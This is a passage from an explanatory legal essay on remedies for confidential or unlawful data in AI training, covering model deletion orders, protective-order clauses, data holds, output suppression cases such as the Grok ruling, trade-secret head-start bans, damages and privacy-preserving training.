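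Deletion is proportionate. Three quarters of the data are unlawful, and the model's only purpose is to do what it learned from those photos. If the start-up ran the app itself, it knew what it had promised its users. Retraining such a model may take days, so the main cost of deletion is buying or collecting lawful pictures, which the start-up should have paid for in the first place. The shops can use another supplier in the meantime. A filter would be no substitute, because every match the model makes depends on its training. A judge would have to weigh the shops' position only if they could not switch quickly, which might be the case for a hospital that used the model to control access to medicines. Delaying deletion by a few weeks would give such a customer time to switch.

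The same inquiries favor keeping the general chatbot that trained on the boiler company's memo. Its developer collected the memo from an account whose user had allowed training, and did not know it was privileged. Destroying the model would undo months of the developer's training work and disrupt millions of users who have never heard of the company. The company would gain almost nothing, because a model can seldom reproduce a document that appeared once in its training data. The developer can also take many steps short of deletion, starting with removing the memo from its logs and datasets.

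Two changes to the facts would strengthen the company's case. If the company had warned the developer before the training run and the developer had used the memo anyway, the developer would be much more culpable. That might justify a heavy payment, but hardly deletion of the model. If the unlawful material were a large, valuable part of the training data, such as millions of private medical records, it would account for much more of what the model could do, and the people in the records would face a real risk of exposure. A judge might then order deletion and give users time to move to another model.

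Developers replace their models often. Deleting a retired model costs almost nothing and harms no users, but by then the developer may have used it to build its successors.

### Copies and descendants that survive

An order against a developer binds the developer, its staff, and others who act in concert with it and know of the order. For a closed model, that may cover nearly every copy, provided the order includes backups and the intermediate versions saved during training. If the model has been published, the order does not reach the copies other people have downloaded, and the developer could not even write to every recipient, as Rite Aid was required to do.

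**Fine-tuned models.** If the start-up had adapted its face model for airports, the airport version would also fall under Everalbum's definition, since the start-up would have developed it "in part" with the unlawful photos. If an airport had bought the weights and fine-tuned them itself, the order wouldn't bind the airport. A regulator could bring a separate case against the airport, but would have to show that the airport itself had broken a rule.

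**Distilled models.** In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. For each token of some collection of texts, the training reduces the error

Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) is the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The error is zero when the two agree. The student takes over none of the teacher's weights and may never see the teacher's training data, so deleting the teacher does nothing to it.

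Whether a deletion order covers a student model, which is trained on the outputs of a teacher model, depends on the order's wording. Cambridge Analytica had to destroy work product that "originated" in the data, and Rite Aid had to destroy models "derived" from the images. Both words fit a student reasonably well. Everalbum had to destroy models it had developed "using" the biometric information. Under that wording, a company could argue that it had developed the student using only the teacher's outputs, and Ring could make much the same argument.

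Distillation does more to preserve a developer's unlawful gain than to spread one person's secret. A model distilled from the start-up's face model would learn to recognise faces, the same ability that the unlawful photos gave the original. A model distilled from the chatbot would probably learn nothing about the memo unless the texts used for distillation mentioned it.

Deleting a model does not delete the outputs it has already produced. A shop may still have a list of people whom the start-up's software matched to suspected thieves, and a guard may keep stopping them. The order against Rite Aid dealt with part of this problem by covering any data derived from the images as well as models, but it did not bind the police.

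## What could replace the remedies that cannot work?

Suppose the boiler company's memo has influenced the weights of a chatbot that millions of people use. Nobody can remove that influence, and a judge is very unlikely to order the whole model destroyed over one document. The company can still ask for money, or for orders that limit what happens to the memo from now on. US law on medical records and trade secrets already provides for some of these orders, and courts have begun to try others on AI companies.

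### Protecting what nobody can return

Hospitals pass patient records to contractors such as billing firms and cloud storage companies. A rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health-privacy law, sets out what their contracts must contain, and the law firm Bricker Graydon's page *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* gives its text. When the contract ends, the contractor must, if feasible, return or destroy all the records it still holds "in any form" and keep no copies. If that isn't feasible, it must keep protecting the records as the contract required, and may use or disclose them only for the purposes that make returning or destroying them infeasible.

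*Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI*, guidance for cloud companies from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the example of a contractor that another law requires to keep the records for longer. The contractor may then hold them only for that legal purpose. The 2025 preservation order put OpenAI in a similar position with its users' deleted chats. If protective orders had a clause like the health rule, a small law firm could have told the court honestly that OpenAI still held a locked copy, without breaching its protective order.

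The fallback, which limits use to the purposes that make return infeasible, is harder to apply to model weights. Suppose a billing firm trains a model on a hospital's records with the hospital's permission, and the contract then ends. If running the model at all counts as such a purpose, the firm could sell it to every hospital in the country, and the limit would mean very little. On a narrower reading, the firm could keep using the model for the work the hospital had agreed to, but could not sell it, publish the weights or train other models from it. The narrower reading fits the rule better, since its aim is to stop a contractor from profiting from records it should have given back.

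Either way, the firm avoids the cost of retraining but has to guard the model for as long as it keeps it. The rule also allows for checking, because under HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* the contractor opens its internal practices, books and records to the department. No regulator supervises a boiler lawsuit, so a judge who borrowed the rule would have to appoint a neutral expert to do the checking.

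The rule's weakness is that the contractor's own choices determine what is feasible. A firm that mixes the records into one large model gets the softer duty, while a competitor that kept them in a separate file has to give them up. *Forget Me Not?*, a law review article on unlearning by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, suggests the opposite default for settlements with regulators, under which the company would have to remove the data from its model if feasible and delete the model if not. This would push companies to build models from which they can remove data. Applying it to the memo, though, would revive the "no bad bytes" problem, in which a developer loses its whole model because of one document.

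The choice between the two defaults could reasonably depend on the developer's fault. A developer that trained on records it knew it had to give back should risk losing the model, while one that received the memo from a user who had no right to upload it should get the health rule's fallback.

The health rule also works only because the contractor signed a contract with the hospital. The chatbot provider has a contract with the customer's lawyer but none with the boiler company. A June 2026 order from a federal court in New York, *Orechovesky v. BNY*, partly closes this gap. *A.I. Protective Order—Again* (Berman, 2026) reports that the order treats any AI model developed using confidential material as confidential too, so nobody may use the model outside the lawsuit. This suits a small model that one side trained for the case. Applying it to a general chatbot would mean closing the service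 to everyone else, and the chatbot's provider never signed the order.

### Acting while deletion still works

The *Orechovesky* order is mostly meant to keep the documents out of training. Like the Colorado clause in *Morgan*, it bars AI tools whose providers train on what users submit. It adds that the system must delete uploaded data regularly on a known schedule, or when the case ends, and must track all the information in it, including who had access. These two conditions make a later deletion easier to check, and would have helped Alan Tillman, who could not certify what OpenAI's backups held.

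The order also names tools that both sides accept, including Westlaw's CoCounsel and the business editions of Google's Gemini, so the parties don't have to argue about each one. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* advises parties to describe the safeguards instead, because products change while a case is running. The New York parties did both, allowing the named tools only as long as the documents aren't used for training.

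Another order from the same court on the same day, in *Pujas v. BDO*, applies its AI rules even to anonymised material. That would matter for the memo, because if the customer's lawyer replaced the engineer's name with "the person who approved the burner in 2021", anybody at the company would still know who she was.

These conditions cost money, mostly for business accounts, and they don't help with a document that somebody has already uploaded. In that case, the company needs to hear about the upload quickly. Berman mentions a third New York order, *Velez v. OnePlus*, with a clause on inadvertent disclosure. Such clauses existed before chatbots. In a case involving Apple, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted the parties' agreement that anyone who discloses discovery material without authority must notify the other side immediately and share everything known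 about how it happened.

For an upload to a chatbot, the notice should state the tool, the type of account, the training setting, the date and the files. It should also mention any feedback the user gave on the answers, since that can override an opt-out from training. Parties could dispute what "immediately" means, so an order could set a deadline of three days. A longer delay would be risky, because users cannot find out when the provider will next select chats for training.

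The difficulty is that the person who broke the rule has to report it. Judges can make this easier by treating a prompt report leniently and charging the full cost of the investigation to anyone who hides an upload. A Northern California standing order, reprinted in eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order* (2026), only requires lawyers and parties to follow existing protective orders and ethical duties when they use AI. That may be enough for a careful lawyer, but the order sets no deadline for reporting a breach.

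### Keeping the memo out of the next model

A notice that arrives after the current model has been trained may still come in time to keep the memo out of the next one. A judge could order the developer to delete the memo from its datasets by a fixed date and not to train on it after that. The developer would search its datasets under a neutral expert's supervision, remove any copies it found and keep a record. The current model would stay in service until its normal retirement.

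This costs almost nothing compared with a training run, and it becomes more useful over time because developers replace their models often. It does not help with the model already in use.

A "next model" built by further training the old weights inherits the memo's influence. A court could hardly require a developer to train from scratch because of one memo, but it could require the developer to disclose whether it had done so, and keep any other duties in force if it had not. An order against a company like Cursor, which keeps updating the same weights, would have to forbid all training on the memo after a certain date.

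The developer also has to recognise the memo if somebody uploads it again. It can recognise exact copies without keeping the text. A hash function turns text into a short code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. The developer cuts the memo into overlapping runs of 40 words, stores the code for each run and destroys the memo. It then computes codes for new training data and drops anything that matches. This misses paraphrases, and it is unsafe for short facts. Someone who obtained the code for a ten-digit account number could compute the codes of all ten billion possible numbers and find the match.

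When music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, they asked the court to keep the lyrics out of future training. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, partly because the publishers had not made clear how many songs the order would cover. The boiler company would not have that problem, because its order would cover a single document. The Munich court has since barred Suno from copying certain songs to train a music model, so courts will sometimes grant such an order. Hutson and colleagues suggest that regulators use a temporary version, a "data hold" that stops further training on suspect data during an investigation. The company could ask for the same hold on the day it learns of the upload, before any judge has decided whether the memo is privileged.

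### Blocking the memo from the model's answers

For the model already in use, a court can order suppression. The publishers and Anthropic agreed on a form of suppression, which Lee approved on 2 January 2025. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing measures against infringing answers, apply similar ones to new models and products, and make no change that materially weakens them. If the publishers find that the measures fail to block lyrics, they can write to Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in detail, either explaining how and when it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it won't. The publishers can then go back to the judge.

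The agreement covers later models, which a single test would not, but it contains no tests and no numerical limit on how often a lyric may appear. The two sides could therefore argue for months about whether a filter had become "materially" weaker.

In March 2026 a Dutch judge went further and banned a result. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online abuse, had sued xAI and two companies in the X group over the chatbot Grok, which users had been asking to undress people in photographs. The companies replied that safeguards introduced in January prevented this. On 9 March, the same day their lawyers rejected in writing any suggestion to the contrary, Offlimits got Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the companies then repeated the foundation's prompts and reported that the version of Grok built into X refused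 them.

Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that xAI and X lost because they had failed to show that their measures against such images worked. The companies had also argued that a complete guarantee was technically impossible, which was hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could not produce the images. xAI had to stop generating them and confirm in writing how it had done so, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. X may not offer Grok on its platform while the breach continues.

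Users had supplied those photographs themselves, so the case is evidence that courts will order suppression, but not that filters hold back memorized text. Jess Asato, a member of parliament, has asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok so that it stops producing sexualised images of her, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026).

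Two German courts have dealt with false statements:

- heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports an interim injunction that made xAI stop Grok from claiming that Campact, a campaign group, lives on taxpayers' money. When heise asked Grok afterwards, it gave the right answer.
- In a case about the AI summaries in Google's search results, PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports possible fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

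One correct answer on one day, as in heise's check, is weak evidence. The two sides should agree on tests for the memo before the judge signs the order. In the Amsterdam case, the companies' lawyers asked Offlimits for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, which would be a sensible minimum record for each test. A neutral expert could write 20 prompts, including the memo's opening lines, longer passages from it, translations and plain questions about the engineer. If 3,000 attempts with one prompt all fail to retrieve the memo's content, the expert can be about 95% confident that the chance of retrieving it with that prompt is below 0.1% per attempt. Running all 20 prompts 3,000 times produces 60,000 answers, which a program can compare with the memo.

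To keep the memo from ending up in the logs again, the expert should test a private copy with the same filters that customers' prompts go through. The expert should also ask about other people with the engineer's name, to see whether the filter blocks too much. The developer would repeat the tests for every new version and every change of numerical precision, because either can bring back text that unlearning had hidden.

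Hutson and colleagues want such orders to state that they control outputs and do not satisfy a duty to delete, and to have records of the remaining risk attached. Otherwise, a developer could later present its filter as proof of deletion.

No filter is perfect, so an absolute ban with daily penalties may make a developer pay for a failure it could not rule out. A threshold permits some leakage and seems fair for a memo that the model can hardly reproduce. An absolute ban is easier to justify in a case like the Dutch one, where a single image can do serious harm, but neither remedy works for an open-weight model.

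### Taking away the head start

In trade-secret cases, courts can take away the advantage gained from stolen information without retrieving the information itself. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, a judge can forbid someone to use a stolen secret. If the secret later becomes public, the ban can continue for a reasonable time to remove the commercial advantage gained from the theft.

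The classic example is *Winston Research v. 3M* (1965). Former employees of 3M had used its secrets to build a competing precision tape recorder. The trial judge barred them from using the secrets for two years, and the appeals court agreed. It reasoned that the ban should remove the former employees' advantage over everyone else, so it should last about as long as honest competitors would need to develop such a machine after 3M's went on sale and they could study it.

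The memo is a poor fit, because a lawyer's estimate of a case doesn't help anyone build boilers. Suppose instead that the customer's expert also works for a rival manufacturer and uses the company's burner drawings to fine-tune the rival's design model. Nobody can remove the drawings from the weights, but if honest engineers would have needed 14 months to reach the same design, a judge can keep the rival's new boiler off the market for that long.

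Compliance with the ban is easy to check, since anyone can see whether a boiler is on sale. Setting the ban's length is hard, because the experts have to estimate how long the work would have taken without the theft. AI tools complicate the estimate, because if they let an honest competitor design the burner in three months, the ban should last three months. The ban also makes customers wait for a boiler that may be better or cheaper.

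The remedy could also apply to an AI developer. A developer that trained on a stolen collection could lose the months it would have spent gathering lawful data, which is close to Lee's argument that a court should take away what the developer saved. But the Act requires misappropriation, and a chatbot provider that received the drawings from a user and had no reason to know they were secret has not misappropriated anything yet.

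The provider's response to a warning matters more. Under the Act, someone who uses a secret acquired by accident or mistake is a wrongdoer only if they learned of the problem before materially changing their position. Training an expensive model would probably count as such a change, so a company that warns the provider before training is much better placed than one that warns it afterwards. In exceptional circumstances, the Act also lets a judge allow further use in return for a reasonable royalty, for no longer than a ban could have lasted. One circumstance it lists is that the user changed position in good faith and a ban would be unfair to them.

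### Putting a price on a leak that may never happen

Money requires no access to the model, but somebody has to decide how much. The simplest formula is

expected loss = chance of disclosure × harm if it happens

Suppose the company would have to pay $2 million more to settle other customers' claims if those customers' lawyers learned the company's own estimate. If the chance of their learning it is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $2,000.

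The chance that the model will produce the passage is hard to estimate. If an expert tries one prompt 1,000 times and the passage never appears, the chance per attempt could still be anything from zero to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, an opponent who tried the same prompt another 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of getting the passage. The test is therefore consistent with any figure from nothing to $1.9 million.

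Courts are reluctant to award damages for a risk alone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses claim damages in federal court. It compared the other files to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. A memo that stays in a model's weights and never appears in an answer is in much the same position, except that the opposing lawyer who uploaded it has read it.

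European courts have been a little more open to compensation. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation under the GDPR, in a case where an electronics shop had handed one customer's papers to another by mistake and got them back within about half an hour. Later that year, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can itself be a harm. That case concerned phone numbers and other details that strangers had collected from Facebook, and the court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate. The engineer might get a similar sum, but the company could not, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

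Profits are no better as a measure for one document. The memo was about 1,000 of 15 trillion training tokens. If the developer had made a $10 billion profit from the model, the memo's share by length would be 67 cents. Taking away profits makes sense for a large unlawful collection, where the share is large enough to justify a dispute.

The parties can avoid calculating damages by agreeing beforehand on a sum owed for each confidential document that someone uploads to a forbidden tool. US courts enforce an agreed sum if it reasonably forecasts a harm that is hard to measure, as the harm from an upload is, but not if it is a penalty. A self-represented person might sign the clause without understanding it and then owe more than they can pay.

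A developer could also promise to pay only if the model outputs a passage of the memo within, say, three years. Nobody would need to estimate the chance of that happening, and the developer, which controls the filters, would pay if they failed. The company would have to prove that the passage came from the model and not from a summary in somebody's mailbox. A dated record of the prompt and the answer, which the expert could reproduce, would normally be enough proof.

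### Designing models that hold less

Developers can also reduce the problem before it arises by recording where each item in their training data came from. Hutson and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for these provenance records and for dataset audits. If the records are good, a developer that receives the company's letter can look up the chat and list the training runs that included it. Otherwise, the company may never find out whether the memo was used in training.

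Recording where training text came from conflicts with another privacy measure. Google and OpenAI protect users by separating some chats from their accounts, which also stops users from deleting those chats. A record linking every training text to an account would make deletion possible, but it would itself be a sensitive database. Labeling each text with a code that only the provider's deletion system could match to an account would be a compromise, though a court could still order the provider to make the match.

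Filtering the training data is much harder to undo than unlearning because it happens before the weights change. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion weights. They removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data, which took less than 1% as much computation as the training. The filtered models did no worse on other subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, over ten times better than methods applied after training.

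That experiment removed a whole subject, which is easier to recognise than one confidential memo about boilers. A filter for names and phone numbers would miss the lawyer's estimate. The filtered models could still use the dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt.

A law firm can let a chatbot use its case files without training it on them. The firm keeps the files in a searchable database, and for each question the software finds the relevant pages and adds them to the prompt. To return a memo, the firm deletes the file and its entry in the search index, then searches again to check that the memo is gone. The index entry needs deleting as carefully as the file because it often holds numerical summaries from which someone might reconstruct part of the text.

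This design preserves most of the recall remedy, so it is the best choice for anyone who knows in advance that they may have to give documents back. But each question sends pages to the company running the model, where they can end up in its logs, and people will still save the answers. Looking documents up also does less than training to teach a model the firm's style or habits of reasoning.

**Differential privacy.** This is a way to train a model so that no single text can influence it much. In each training step, the software computes the gradient for every text separately and scales down any that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise before changing the weights:

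new weights = old weights − η × (sum of the scaled gradients + noise) / B

where B is the number of texts in the batch. The scaling limits how far the memo can push the weights, and the noise hides the push that remains. The result is a guarantee of the same form as the one for certified unlearning, except that it compares two training runs:

Pr(an outcome, with the memo in the data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(the same outcome, without it) + δ

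The outcome can be anything that happens to the model later, including a million attempts to extract information from it. A smaller ε means more noise and a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

Google released a model of this sort with 1 billion weights, VaultGemma, in September 2025. It has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion for each stretch of 1,024 tokens, roughly the length of the memo. Since e² is about 7.4, no outcome is more than about 7.4 times more likely with the memo than without it. A model that never trained on the memo has practically no chance of producing 50 tokens in the lawyer's exact words, and multiplying that chance by 7.4 leaves it negligible. But the same model might guess the estimated value of the case correctly 5% of the time, and the bound would then allow a model trained on the memo to be correct 37% of the time. Differential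 privacy therefore protects wording and account numbers far better than facts that people can guess.

Copies weaken the guarantee. If the memo appears in four separate stretches of the data, ε for the four together is 8, and e⁸ is almost 3,000. The developer would have to remove duplicates first, and would still miss paraphrases.

Training a model with differential privacy lowers its quality. Google estimated that VaultGemma, which was trained this way, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. But when Google gave it 50 tokens from its training data, it showed no detectable tendency to continue with the next 50. A company selling a general chatbot would not accept a model five years behind to protect a few memos. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records might accept some loss of quality, though the privacy guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning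 data.

Hutson and colleagues see differential privacy as one layer alongside filters for everyday safety and retraining in shards for removals that the law requires. They also warn that companies may treat the technical fix as a formality and stop asking whether they had any right to the data.

### An order for the boiler memo

Suppose the customer's lawyer uploaded the memo in March, the provider released a model trained on it in the autumn, and the company has only now found out. It cannot get everything back, so it could ask for the following.

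| Part of the order | Who has to act | Who has adopted or proposed something similar |
|---|---|---|
| The memo stays privileged, and nobody on the customer's side may use it | The customer, the lawyer and their experts | Federal Rules 26 and 502 already provide for this |
| Name the tool, account, settings and dates, and everyone who received the summary | The lawyer | The judge in *Morgan* ordered a party to name his AI tools, and the judge in *Tate* ordered a list of uploaded documents |
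| Delete the chat, the file and the summaries, and confirm the date of each deletion | The lawyer | Return-or-destroy clauses cover such copies, and the *Orechovesky* order adds scheduled deletion by the provider |
| Lock away any copy that cannot yet be deleted, and use it only for the reason it must stay | The lawyer and the provider | The US health-privacy rule |
| Remove the memo from datasets by a fixed date, and never train on it again | The provider | The Munich court barred Suno from copying songs for training, and Hutson and colleagues propose data holds |
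| Block the memo from answers, and repeat agreed tests for every new version | The provider | The Amsterdam District Court ordered suppression, Anthropic accepted it for lyrics, and Hutson and colleagues propose tests of the remaining risk |
| Do the same for derived models, and tell the companies that received the weights | The provider | France's CNIL expects developers to pass on corrections, and Hutson and colleagues would extend orders to derived models |
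| Pay the company's costs, and a fixed sum if a passage comes out | The lawyer or his client for the costs, the provider for the leak | The judge in *Airbnb v. Tillman* awarded expenses, but no court appears to have ordered payment on a leak |

The judge in the boiler case can order the lawyer to do everything the table lists for them. The provider is not a party, so its duties require its consent or a separate claim against it, for example under copyright or trade-secret law. It has some reason to consent, because deleting a file and adding a filter costs far less than responding to a subpoena, and a written promise limited to one document sets no precedent for retraining.

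The data hold should come first, because the provider may be preparing its next dataset while the lawyers negotiate. The tests can wait a few weeks, and the customer's lawyer should pay for them, since the provider did not choose to receive the memo. The provider's duties could end when it retires the last model trained on the memo or built from such a model, and it would have to confirm this in writing.
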